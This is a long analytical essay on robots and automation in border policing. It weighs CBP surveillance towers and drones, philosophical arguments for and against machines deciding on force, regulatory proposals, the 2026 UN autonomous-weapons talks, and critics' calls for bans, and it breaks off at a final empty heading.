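Searching rough country at night is dangerous, and machines can do much of the searching. But agents become safer only if the agency doesn't use the hours saved for riskier work. Automation protects an agent who would otherwise patrol a canyon alone, but it adds risk when it frees an agent from watching a console to go and intercept people. CBP promises both fewer agents in the field and more agents free for fieldwork, and these goals conflict. Injury records sorted by task could show which effect is larger, because they would show whether agents get hurt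 mostly while searching for people or while chasing and arresting them.

### Finding people early

Supporters also expect a smart wall to save lives. In the vision Phippen describes, towers would spot migrants lost in the desert, and agents would capture and safely deport them. Towers bought for enforcement can therefore also help agents find people who need rescue.

Early warning may also make interceptions calmer. Wolf writes that alerts give agents "vital intelligence before arrival at the scene", and a drone can keep hovering and sending information as events unfold. Suppose two agents are walking towards six people in the dark. If the agents know that two are children and nobody appears to be armed, they can approach slowly, bring water and avoid driving the group towards a cliff. If they meet the group without warning, both sides have only a second or two to guess what the other will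 do.

CBP agents use drones often. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Border Patrol* reports 23,952 small-drone flights in fiscal 2025 up to June and 7,926 "assists", or about one for every three flights. The count of assists does not separate rescues from arrests.

A tower can lead to a rescue only if it detects the person in time and someone goes to help. The Southern Border Communities Coalition, an advocacy group, says that surveillance can push migrants onto more dangerous routes, and *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) asks why the equipment has not detected people before they die. The rescue argument holds only if towers lead agents to more people in danger than they drive into danger. The argument about calmer interceptions depends on how often the software's description is right. Agents wrongly told to expect a rifle will probably arrive more frightened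 than agents told nothing.

### A machine that can afford to wait

Around 2010, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a moral argument for armed robots, though he was writing about soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it if necessary. Its designers can also leave out fear and anger, as well as the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing expectations. Arkin noted that this tendency may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

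Arkin thought that robots could behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he cited a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* extends the argument to soldiers who do nothing wrong. A human in doubt "might rightly have to err on the side of self-defense", while a robot could hold its fire.

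In policing, the argument is that a robot could wait longer than a human officer before shooting, because it would risk only damage to itself. An agent alone at night who sees a man reach into his jacket may shoot before she is sure he has a gun, because she could die if she waits. A robot in her place could wait to see what he pulled out. The argument is stronger for police than for soldiers in one respect. Under the human rights rules that Brehm describes, officers may use force to defend a person from unlawful violence. A robot is not a person, so an attack on the robot alone would not give it that reason to shoot.

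But the robot also has to interpret what it sees correctly. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical police drone searching an abandoned building where people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her. Its lack of fear does not prevent the mistake, because it fires to protect the man rather than itself. People make similar mistakes. In Sweden, three police officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun. Judging the argument requires knowing how many wrongful shootings come from fear, how many come from misreading the scene, and whether software would misread it less often. Arkin's figures are on soldiers in Iraq, so they cannot settle this for border agents. He also listed distinguishing combatants from civilians among the "daunting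 problems" that remained.

An expendable robot could prevent some shootings without software deciding when it fires, because an officer controlling it from a console is also out of danger and can wait just as long before firing. Arkin had doubts about distance, however. He cited research suggesting that people who kill from far away can avoid thinking of their targets as human, and pointed to abuses of Predator and Reaper drones that had human operators. These concerns are reasons to supervise remote operators closely, but a remotely operated robot still offers most of the benefit to an agency that wants fewer shootings by frightened officers, and it doesn't rely on software to recognise a threat.

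Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, would go further than Arkin. In a 2014 paper on autonomous weapons and the rule of law, he defended automating law enforcement, partly on the grounds that designers can build machines without human biases. MacIntosh (2021) argues in *Fire and Forget* that what matters is "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. He thinks we would choose a good robot that would not kill an undeserving person over a bad human who would. He opposes keeping a human in the loop or on the loop where the delay would lead to worse results.

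In an example that could have come from the Arizona desert, MacIntosh says that someone dying of thirst would accept water from a supply drone without feeling insulted that a machine had selected him. He asks why being harmed by a machine should be different. This is a fair answer to the claim that robots offend human dignity, but it doesn't deal with mistakes, because using force on the wrong person harms him and giving him water doesn't.

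MacIntosh also argues that an autonomous weapon may be justified when there are too few people to guard a remote power installation. He finds such weapons easiest to justify where only an enemy is likely to come near. That is rarely true of a border, which ranchers, hikers and asylum seekers also use. *Robots and Respect*, which reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics, argues that the case for calling autonomous weapons inherently evil is weaker than some critics have maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban.

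### From watching to force

The case for automation is most widely accepted for detection. The arguments about staffing, tedium and rescue all apply there, and a mistake usually only points a camera at the wrong person. Some groups oppose the surveillance towers; EFF, for instance, objects that their cameras cover towns, backyards and school playgrounds. That is an objection to surveillance more than to automation, because it would apply equally if people did all the watching.

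Using drones for pursuit is more controversial. A drone can keep a group in view while agents drive towards it, which saves staff time and may help agents find someone who is lost. The drone may also frighten people into running. Wolf supports drones that launch from docks and track cartel members, but he writes that investigations, arrests and interviews "can only be performed by trained agents". He also describes judging whether someone poses a threat as part of an agent's job.

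CBP and the suppliers of its surveillance towers argue for automating surveillance, but not the use of force. Explicit arguments for letting software decide when to use force come mainly from scholars such as Arkin and MacIntosh, who were thinking mostly of war. The agencies' case for automation is therefore strongest for systems that do little more than detect people.

### How shortages turn approval into supervision

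An agency can intend to have agents approve every step and still gradually stop doing so. Each alert takes an agent's time to approve, and the number of alerts can grow much faster than the number of agents. GAO found that CBP deployed more surveillance technology on the northern border between fiscal 2019 and 2024 while the number of agents there fell.

In the earlier example of a night crossing, an agent who received forty alerts an hour had ninety seconds for each. CBP plans to nearly triple its number of towers. If her alerts grew as fast, to about 110 an hour, she would have 33 seconds for each. If she needs a minute to look at the picture and decide whether to send a drone, she can handle only sixty alerts an hour, and about fifty would go unanswered.

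Better software could reduce the number of false alerts. Otherwise the agency can hire more people, accept some missed crossings, or let the drone launch unless the agent objects. The last option needs no new staff, but the drone will launch even if the agent never opens the alert. A supervisor who has just read a report about missed crossings will find this option attractive, especially since launching a drone seems minor compared with arresting someone.

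Automation can also remove a human check even when the rules on approval stay the same. With older towers, agents at a command centre watched the video. Anduril's system can send coordinates straight to the phones of agents nearby, and Phippen sums up the selling point as "no middlemen". This gets agents moving sooner, but it removes a colleague who might have noticed that the system had mistaken a calf for a person.

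CBP could still truthfully say that agents make the final decision, because an agent could call the drone back or decline to follow it. To keep approval meaningful, the agency would have to limit launches to the number its agents had time to consider. Some alerts would then go unanswered because of the same staff shortage that the drones were supposed to relieve.

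## The case for leaving stops and force to people

Some people take a position between those who want more automation and those who want no border robots at all. They accept machines that watch and follow people, such as a tower that spots walkers in the dark, but believe a human being must decide every stop, detention and use of force.

Some supporters of human control want regulation, with limits on robots written into police rules before the robots enter service. Others want governments to ban weapons that choose their own targets, because they think no rules could make such weapons acceptable. Regulation can be stricter than a ban. One proposal for CBP would forbid a robot to use force even with an officer at the controls, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would normally allow this.

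### Rules for a robot on patrol

That proposal dates from when CBP was testing its robot dog. *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, contains a draft of a new chapter for the agency's use-of-force policy. The draft defines a "mobile sentry device" as any mobile machine used for surveillance, such as a legged robot, a self-driving car or a quadcopter, whether it runs itself or an officer steers it.

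The central proposed rule is that no force delivered by a robot or drone counts as "reasonable". American courts judge police force by asking whether a reasonable officer on the scene could have used it. An agent who shoots a man can therefore defend the shooting by showing that she had good reason to fear for her life. Under the proposed rule, an agent who fired the same shot through a robot would break U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) policy whatever the man was doing. A court might still find the shot constitutional, since an agency's policy doesn't change the Fourth Amendment, but CBP could discipline her.

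The robot could not fire a gun, release pepper spray, hit anyone with a limb or immobilise a vehicle. Agents could not use it to detain or arrest people, or to intimidate them with the threat of either. It would have to stay at least two feet (60 centimetres) from everyone except its authorised operators.

A drone or robot could still bring aid and connect people to an agent by sound or video. The Federation suggests that a drone approaching someone in distress might land and show a harmless video, while a legged robot might sit with its legs tucked under it and play recordings in several languages. The robot would drop water or medicine on the ground instead of handing it over, and might play a ringing tone before an agent came on the line. In the night crossing described earlier, the agent could ask through the drone whether any of the six people was hurt. She could not order them to stop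 and sit down, even in her own voice, because that would be using the drone to detain them.

The Federation has practical reasons for treating force by an officer and force by software alike. An agency can arm a robot after buying it, and the maker of CBP's robot dog was already working with another company to mount weapons on its machines. Most companies that sell legged robots in the United States forbid customers to harm or intimidate people with them, but those policies have no enforcement mechanism. A rule that doesn't depend on autonomy also still applies after a software update changes how much the robot does by itself.

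The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, would be a poor substitute for the proposed chapter. The directive assumes that the people a robot meets are enemy fighters, while the chapter presumes that they are all civilians. The Federation argues that if CBP followed the directive, a robot could kill someone on a routine patrol without violating it, as long as a human had meaningful control of the robot at the time.

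The draft covers only mobile devices, so it would not apply to a gun or loudspeaker on a fixed tower. It is also unclear about chases. The Federation cites American Civil Liberties Union figures for 2010 to 2021 on migrants who died in incidents involving CBP staff on duty. Of these deaths, 44% resulted directly from a pursuit by vehicle or on foot, and 22% from medical distress that began before anyone from CBP arrived. These figures are a reason to prefer robots that bring water to robots that give chase. In its conclusion, the Federation would forbid robots to pursue anyone, but the proposed chapter contains no such ban. If CBP adopted the chapter word for word, a drone could drive a frightened group towards a canyon from well over two feet away, unless someone counted the chase as intimidation.

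### What police-law scholars would allow

In July 2016, police in Dallas attached a pound of explosive to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot dead five officers. The Federation's rule would forbid CBP to do the same. Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016) starts with the Dallas case and then considers robots that might one day make such decisions themselves. Joh would place a moratorium on the use of those robots in policing until policies exist on control, security and accountability.

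Joh doubts that a human in the loop would be enough, because an officer asked to approve a robot's decision may be unable to tell how the robot reached it. Under the law on reasonable force, courts give officers wide latitude because those officers make split-second judgements while fearing for their lives. A robot has no fear, so Joh also asks whether the law should let it use force in fewer situations than a human officer.

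In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari propose a general test for which police powers should extend to robots. They separate rules that constrain the police, such as the need for reasonable suspicion before stopping someone, from rules that empower them, such as permission to pat a stopped person down for weapons. Constraints should generally apply to robots too, since an arbitrary search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot conducts it. A power should carry over only if people want robots doing that job and the reason for the power still applies. A pat-down protects the officer from a hidden weapon, so there is little reason to allow it when the officer is ten miles away.

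One reason for scepticism about letting robots make stops is that people who don't trust the robot may not accept the stop as fair. On this view, robots perhaps should not stop anyone, or should do so only under a human officer's supervision. Allowing supervised stops partly gives up the principle of leaving stops to people, because the supervising officer may be only on the loop, able to intervene while the robot decides whom to stop.

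Isaacs and colleagues call lethal autonomous weapons a "non-starter" for police and see a strong case against arming police robots at all. They expect some places to arm them anyway, so they also propose conditions. Because the operator is safe, police would have to try harder to calm the situation before using force. Lawmakers might allow a robot to use force only where it replaced lethal force with something milder. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and an independent review would examine each case in public. The lock would delay the use of force, which hardly matters when a man threatens only the robot but could matter a great deal if he is aiming at a hostage.

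Nobody yet knows whether officers would use more force or less from a distance. An operator may find it easier to hurt someone they see only on a screen, and Isaacs and colleagues quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game. Several officers deciding together might each feel less responsible, or the calmest of them might prevail. It's easier to see how a robot that only watches can prevent violence. In Chula Vista, California, the police sent a drone to check a report of a man waving a gun. The operator saw that the gun was a lighter and told the officers heading there that the man was unarmed.

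Isaacs and colleagues would define police robots narrowly, so that the police need fresh approval from elected lawmakers for each new type. The Federation wants a definition broad enough that it never needs updating. The two approaches are compatible because the narrow definition limits what lawmakers permit and the broad one extends what CBP forbids, so both keep a new kind of machine out of use until someone decides to allow it.

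A strict rule may not last. San Francisco approved the use of force by police robots in 2022, then reversed the decision after a public backlash, and opinion could shift back just as fast. Joh expects American police to resist any ban on lethally armed robots once criminals start using them. Isaacs and colleagues worry that if a ban kept the police from using a robot that could have saved many lives, lawmakers might scrap the rules in a hurry. Joh would attach conditions to federal money for robots to get uniform rules across thousands of local forces. Congress could legislate directly for CBP, a federal agency, as the EU did when its AI Act required human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used at borders.

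### The arguments for a ban

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. In reports to the UN, which Brehm summarises, and in a 2016 article on autonomous weapons in domestic policing, he argued that a human should decide whether to use force.

1. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere object.
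2. A decision to kill respects both only if a human being deliberates about it and could still decide against it.
3. Software applies criteria fixed in advance and does not deliberate in this sense.
4. A state that lets software decide whom to kill therefore violates both, even if the software picks the same target as a careful officer would.

Heyns also doubted that programmers could translate the law's value judgements into code, but this argument doesn't depend on that doubt. He had police in mind as well as soldiers. In a February 2016 report on the policing of protests, he and the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly called for a ban on autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

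Asaro (2016), in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, argues from the nature of police work by imagining an engineer who has to build a robot officer. His first premise, taken from UN principles adopted in Havana in 1990, is that police may use violent force only against an imminent threat of death or grave injury, and must be able to account for it to the public. His second is that recognising a threat requires working out what someone intends. A person reaching into a pocket may be going for a gun or for identity papers. A Sikh may carry a knife for religious reasons, and people in some American states may carry guns openly. A deaf man may not respond to a shouted order, and a woman having a seizure cannot obey one.

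Communication between the police and the public has to work in both directions. Asaro points out that if the two have different ideas of what a threatening gesture looks like, people can't know how to show that they are cooperating. This is a serious problem in the desert at night, where a drone's loudspeaker may use a language the people below don't understand. Asaro doubts that any foreseeable machine could meet these demands, and concludes that nobody should authorise one to use violent force.

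Human officers often fail to meet the standards for using force too. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, expert witnesses went through the video frame by frame. They interpreted a movement of King's ankle, while officers were beating him on the ground, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Asaro uses the case to warn engineers against copying police expertise. It also weakens his argument, because a machine could make many mistakes and still improve on officers like those. He answers that existing police practice is far too low a standard. That is a fair objection to using it as the standard for approving a robot, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do if the only alternative is the existing police.

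Human Rights Watch combined both kinds of argument in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), which covers policing as well as war. It argued that software cannot judge whether killing someone is necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and that victims would have no real remedy because no person could fairly be held responsible for what the machine did. It added that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. It concluded that governments should ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone builds them. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the organisation added arguments from privacy, peaceful assembly and the rule against discrimination, which apply even when nobody dies.

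The table compares the ban with the regulatory proposals.

| Proposal | Software decides to use force | Officer uses force through a robot | Robot stops or holds someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Never | Never | Never |
| Joh | Not until policies exist | Under national rules | Under national rules |
| Isaacs and colleagues | Never, if lethal | Preferably never; otherwise under strict conditions | Perhaps never, or only under supervision |
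| Human Rights Watch | Never | Outside the ban | Outside the ban unless the robot decides to use force |

Better technology would weaken Asaro's argument and part of Human Rights Watch's. If software recognised threats more reliably than officers do, critics could no longer oppose it for misjudging them. Lawmakers could also create remedies, for instance by making the agency pay for any harm its robots cause. Letting the machine decide would still be wrong under the argument from dignity, so the case for a permanent ban depends mostly on that argument.

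### A remote officer or a program

Suppose a drone fires a stun weapon at a man beside a border fence. Either an officer forty miles away gives the order after watching him for a minute, or the software decides. The man sees the same drone and feels the same shock in both cases. If dignity requires a human decision, he must be treated better when the officer decides, and it's not obvious how.

The best argument for leaving stops and force to people is that an officer who stops a man or uses force on him has thought about it and could have decided not to. She might have noticed that he was crying, or remembered a man she had misjudged the year before, and held back for a reason no programmer had foreseen. Afterwards he can demand an explanation, and she can admit that she was wrong. A program only checks whether its conditions are met and acts whenever they are.

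This answer depends on the officer actually thinking about the man before she approves the shock. If she is working through forty alerts an hour and approves it after a glance at the label "person with rifle", she has given him no real thought, and the dignity argument counts against her approval as it would against a decision made by software. Sharkey takes a similar position, rejecting control by an officer who merely confirms the machine's choice. The Federation's rule avoids this difficulty by forbidding the shock in both versions.

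One objection to the dignity argument is that it would also rule out much ordinary warfare, since a gunner who shells a map square does not deliberate about each soldier in it. The objection is strong in war but much weaker in policing, because human rights law already requires officers to have a reason for using force against the particular person. Accepting the dignity argument would therefore require less change in border policing than in war, where campaigners most often use it.

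A harder objection is that the rule would leave some people worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers wrongly shot four people in every thousand armed confrontations and software wrongly shot two. Keeping the decision with officers would then mean that two more people were wrongly shot in every thousand confrontations. MacIntosh, who argued that what matters is that the right thing happens, would say that the rule had sacrificed those two people for the sake of a procedure.

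Defenders can reply that a state may not wrong one person to spare another. Most people would object to jailing a defendant on a program's verdict without a hearing, even if the program made fewer mistakes than juries do. But a trial leaves time to listen, while an officer facing a raised rifle would not hear out the person holding it either. The reply is therefore least convincing in the emergencies where Asaro's principles allow violent force. Defenders can reply more practically that nobody has shown software would make fewer mistakes, and that an officer at a console is out of danger and can also wait.

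Dignity is a good reason to keep the decision with people when software does no better than they do, or when nobody knows how the two compare. If software proved much safer, a defender of the ban would have to accept the extra deaths or allow exceptions.

### Stun weapons and short stops

Most of what a border robot might do to people would not kill them, so the argument from the right to life applies less directly. It still applies to some weapons that police describe as non-lethal. According to Joh, at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers. A shock that a healthy person would survive on a pavement could be fatal at the edge of a canyon or in the Rio Grande.

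The dignity argument applies to more than killing. In 2013 Heyns applied his principle to other grave consequences as well as death, and a person can be treated as an object without being killed. But the argument needs a limit. Automatic passport gates at airports turn travellers away every day, and few people feel degraded by it, mainly because an officer deals with them a minute or two later.

One reasonable way to limit the dignity argument would be to consider how much someone stands to lose before a human hears them. A traveller at the gate loses a minute. If a drone keeps six people sitting on cold ground for half an hour, they lose much more, especially if one of them is ill. An officer can't undo an electric shock, however soon they arrive. By this measure, the argument applies to stun weapons and all except the shortest stops, but not to a drone that only follows people.

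The argument may even be stronger for detention than for shooting, although less is at stake. A detained man usually has something to say, and there is time to hear it. He may be a citizen, he may want to ask for asylum, or his daughter may be a mile behind him. An officer who hears this can change her mind about what to do.

A machine that understands speech might translate a stopped person's answer better than the officer could, and might follow the correct procedure more often. The two sides disagree about whether the machine has really heard that person. Heyns thinks the decision needs someone who understands what it would mean to lose a child in the desert, while MacIntosh thinks it is enough that somebody finds the child, even if a machine worked out that they should look.

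The regulatory version reaches much the same result without settling this dispute. Agents have to come out anyway to physically detain people, so leaving the decision to detain with them causes little difficulty once they arrive. The difficulty arises earlier, when a drone arrives in three minutes and the nearest agents need thirty. An agent could decide to give the order herself and speak it through the drone, which would take her about a minute. The Federation would forbid this too, and would accept that some people walk away before anyone reaches them.

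### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts the use in war of weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons.

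Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

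The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

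Even a strict protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would probably not apply to peacetime border policing. The CCW covers armed conflict, and when states extended it to civil wars in 2001, they expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. As Brehm noted in 2017, the CCW talks on autonomous weapons deal with weapons only as means of warfare, and the text the experts had drafted by 2025 took its rules from the laws of war. A new protocol could define its own scope more widely, but every state would have to agree. As things stand, the protocol could apply to guns on a frontier between warring armies, but not to an armed drone that US Customs and Border Protection flew over migrants in Arizona.

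A ban on military use of autonomous weapons would not necessarily extend to police. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it for riot control. An autonomous stun drone could likewise be forbidden on the battlefield but lawful at a border post, unless human rights law or national law prohibited it.

Campaigners who want a treaty that covers the police may have better prospects at the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025 also dealt with human rights. A majority there could start negotiations without American or Russian consent, but neither country would have to join the resulting treaty.

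## The case against border robots altogether

Some critics would want an agency's drones and towers gone even if trained officers with time to think made every decision to stop someone or use force. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Toronto, argues in *Ghost Sharks, Robo-Dogs, and the Theater of Border Technologies* (2026) that rules aimed only at the most dramatic machines may leave the rest of the system in place. That system includes visa algorithms and biometric registers, which attract much less attention than a robot dog.

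E. Tendayi Achiume, a law professor at UCLA, made a similar case to governments as the UN's special rapporteur on racism. *Racial and xenophobic discrimination and the use of digital technologies* (Achiume, 2021) called for an immediate moratorium on buying, selling and using surveillance technology in border enforcement until robust human rights safeguards exist. It also called for outright bans on any technology that could not meet human rights standards. In *HRC 48 Oral Statement*, Ebadolahi welcomed her findings on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union in San Diego and Imperial Counties, which border Mexico.

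In Europe, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition of digital rights and migrants' groups has campaigned since 2023 against AI in migration control. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, a member said its name was a call for a world where "human mobility is met with care, not surveillance".

These critics ask for different things. Achiume's moratorium would end once the safeguards existed. The coalition sought bans on particular uses of AI, and Protect Not Surveil's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) also urges campaigners to resist any further growth of surveillance. In *The UK's AI Borders*, an investigation on the Migrants' Rights Network website, Sam opposes renewing the British contract for Anduril's towers on the Channel coast. But none of these demands depends on how autonomous the machine is.

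### A wrong that people approve

The main argument against border robots is that the policy they are used to enforce causes the harm. If a state uses a drone to keep people from claiming asylum, an officer who approves each of the drone's steps is still carrying out that policy, though more carefully.

Achiume gives the example of European surveillance drones over the Mediterranean, which spot migrants' boats so that the Libyan coastguard can intercept them and take the passengers back to Libya. Noor writes in *Humans as data* that human rights organisations have documented widespread torture in Libyan detention camps. An officer could study the drone's video for ten minutes, confirm that it shows a boat full of people and decide to alert the coastguard. Human control would have worked as its supporters want, but the passengers would still end up in a camp.

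Achiume took this example from a campaign group's submission, which cited a news report. The European Commission insisted that the drones were only for civilian surveillance. That doesn't contradict the account, because a civilian drone can also transmit a boat's position.

The argument also needs the premise that the technology adds to the harm. If the policy does all the harm, grounding the drone would leave the harm in place, and the coastguard would find boats some other way. Achiume answers that digital technology increases the "scope and precision" of discrimination at borders. This is plausible for aircraft like those Noor describes, which Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, hired to fly for up to 36 hours at a time. The Libyan example shows how a drone can serve the policy, but not how many passengers would have reached Europe without the drone.

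Molnar also thinks the policy fails to deter migration. In York University's *Deadly border technologies are increasingly employed to violently deter migration* (2024), she describes watching a young man climb the border wall in Nogales, Arizona, jump down beneath a surveillance tower and run off into a quiet neighbourhood. This crossing proves only that a tower doesn't stop everyone, and one anecdote can't settle her wider claim that people desperate for safety will keep coming.

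### Tests on people who cannot refuse

Achiume objects that governments and companies try out technology on migrants who have little or no chance to refuse. Drug researchers, by contrast, must first get their subjects' consent. She argues that borders attract such experiments because foreigners usually have fewer legal protections than citizens, and because governments have wide powers over immigration that courts often cannot review. Migrants can therefore rarely stop an experiment or sue over it afterwards.

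Her best-known example is iBorderCtrl, an EU project that tried to automate lie detection by using software to scan travellers' faces while they answered questions. The EU piloted the software in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, and in 2019 it reportedly failed a test at the Serbian-Hungarian border. The case shows that the EU took a scientifically doubtful technology as far as field trials, but not that anyone lost an asylum claim because of a wrong result or that the people tested had no choice.

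Consent is a clearer problem with drones. Achiume reports that Frontex tested military-grade drones over the Mediterranean and Aegean for use in finding and intercepting migrants' boats. Passengers in a dinghy cannot opt out of being filmed, and probably don't know that a trial is under way.

An agency could avoid much of this by testing on volunteers. CBP, for example, could pay its own staff to walk past a new tower at night, some carrying children's dolls and some carrying fake rifles. But testing continues after the tower enters service. When Anduril's engineers retrained their software to stop raising alerts about cyclists, they were learning from people who had never agreed to help.

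In *Towards Dignity-Preserving HRI*, Ghoshal and Brandão share this worry but reach a milder conclusion. They study robot kiosks that screen travellers, and point out that research on trust in robots usually assumes people can walk away, which nobody can do at passport control. Yet they propose redesigning the kiosks with migrants' help and keeping human oversight of important decisions. Lack of consent is therefore a strong objection to careless trials, but it supports a complete ban only if no redesign could give travellers a real choice.

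More trials are likely. On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law for Frontex. According to the Protect Not Surveil coalition's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026), the proposal includes powers for the agency to test drones, sensors and AI tools and then buy the successful ones in bulk, with a total budget of nearly €12 billion for 2028–2034. The coalition predicts that a new Frontex rapid reaction force will carry out illegal pushbacks, forcing people back across a border without examining their claims to protection.

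### Watching everyone to find a few

A surveillance tower has to watch everyone in range before it can alert an agent to a smuggler. Critics apply the rule of proportionality to this watching, before anyone has been stopped. They weigh the privacy of everyone the tower watches, day after day, against the benefit of finding the few people agents have a reason to look for.

Achiume gives the example of the Tohono O'odham Nation, whose reservation lies near the Mexican border in Arizona. A network of 55 towers with cameras, radar and heat sensors, then under construction along the border, also covered the reservation. A resident who drives to see a cousin every evening may pass the same cameras hundreds of times a year without going near the border fence. EFF makes the same complaint on behalf of everyone who lives, works or seeks refuge in the borderlands.

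Keeping a human in the loop does not protect this driver from surveillance, because the tower has already watched her by the time an agent decides whether to send a patrol. An approval rule could protect her only if it applied to switching on the camera.

Automation could even help her a little. If software shows agents only its alerts, fewer people see her drive past than if an officer watches the video all night. The size of that benefit depends on what the agency stores, for how long, and who can search it later. In Britain, Sam asked whether the Home Office used data from the Channel towers in asylum cases, and was still waiting for an answer in April 2025. Without such facts, nobody can complete the proportionality test, for or against the towers.

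Researchers and campaigners also told Achiume that border surveillance would worsen racial inequality in policing and discourage free speech. Unlike the coverage of the reservation, which is a fact, this is a prediction, and testing it would require comparing communities before and after the towers arrived.

### From the border to the city

EFF describes the borderlands as a "testing ground and entry point" for military surveillance that police later bring to the rest of the country. CBP flies large Predator drones to patrol the border, and in a well-documented case in May 2020, it sent one over Minneapolis during protests about the police killing of George Floyd. A crew on the ground controlled the drone, so a rule against autonomous flight would not have prevented the flight.

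Molnar's examples, which are robot dogs, support the argument less well. Police in Honolulu used one during the Covid-19 pandemic to take homeless people's temperatures, until a public outcry ended the programme. New York's police dropped their robot dogs after protests and brought them back in April 2023. But in *Robo Dogs and Refugees*, an early 2022 article with the journalist Todd Miller, Molnar noted that police in both cities had used the machines before the Department of Homeland Security announced its own border tests. The same kind of robot clearly spreads between soldiers, police and border agents, but in this case it did not start at the border.

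Critics also fear that agencies will arm robots they bought for surveillance. The Dallas police showed with their bomb-disposal robot that this is technically easy, but whether CBP would ever do it is uncertain. In 2022 Molnar and Miller predicted that armed robot dogs and drones with stun weapons would fill border zones. In April 2026 Molnar wrote that rescue groups in Arizona and Texas had not seen robot dogs crossing the desert, but that this didn't prove they weren't there.

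Noor, who works for Stop Killer Robots, predicts that machines perfected on migrants will later be used to control protests or keep oppressive governments in power. The Minneapolis flight makes the prediction about protests easier to believe. But it used a camera to watch a protest, which is still far from letting a machine use force on protesters.

### Lawful borders, armed patrols and rescue

Governments reply that states may control who enters. International law does let them turn most foreigners away, within limits such as the ban on sending refugees back to persecution. On this view, a drone that helps with a lawful task should be restricted rather than banned.

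Achiume answers that violations based on race or national origin "cannot be dismissed as permissible distinctions between citizens and non-citizens". This answer covers pushbacks and racial profiling, but not a tower that alerts agents who then listen properly to every asylum claim. To condemn that tower too, a critic has to say that ordinary border control is unjust. Achiume moves in this direction in *Digital Racial Borders* by tracing passports, as a means of deciding who may travel, to the strategies of European colonial empires.

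Her argument extends to the automatic gates at Dublin airport, which passengers from the EU and a few other rich countries can use while everyone else has to see an officer. Nobody is hurt or deported, but she sees a separate border for people from mostly white, affluent countries. The Irish government could reply that EU citizens have a treaty right to enter and other travellers do not. Someone who accepts that reply will probably also accept some border towers.

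Another reply is that the alternative to drones may be armed patrols. If CBP removed its towers, it might send more agents with guns, and a migrant could be worse off meeting two nervous officers than being followed by a camera. Molnar and Miller reject this choice because they see "armed agents, imposed walls, or robo-dogs" as parts of one militarised border. Recent spending supports them up to a point, since the American "smart wall" has brought more steel fencing as well as more towers. Euronews' *EU adds €130 million to drone funding in border security push* (2026) reports that drone budgets are growing in Europe too. This spending doesn't show what a government would do if a court or parliament took the machines away, though it might well hire more guards.

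The hardest objection to answer is that sensors used to catch people can also find them when they are drowning. The Home Office used this argument to keep the locations of the Channel towers secret. It said that publishing them could put migrants in "even greater jeopardy" by making boats harder for rescue patrols to detect. Sam doubts that the government is sincere, because the government also punishes people for making the crossing, and argues that surveillance pushes them towards more dangerous routes. A tower can find a sinking boat whatever the government's reasons for building it, but if surveillance does push people towards more dangerous routes, that harm could outweigh the rescues.

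A better answer is to separate rescue from enforcement. Protect Not Surveil wants governments to move money from technology that punishes people to measures that protect them. A rescue service could fly its own drones and refuse to share their video with border police. These drones would still sense people near a border and act on what they sensed, but the argument about policy would no longer apply to them. Critics would still have to ensure that the rescue drones were operating before the towers came down.

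### Two objections to the same drone

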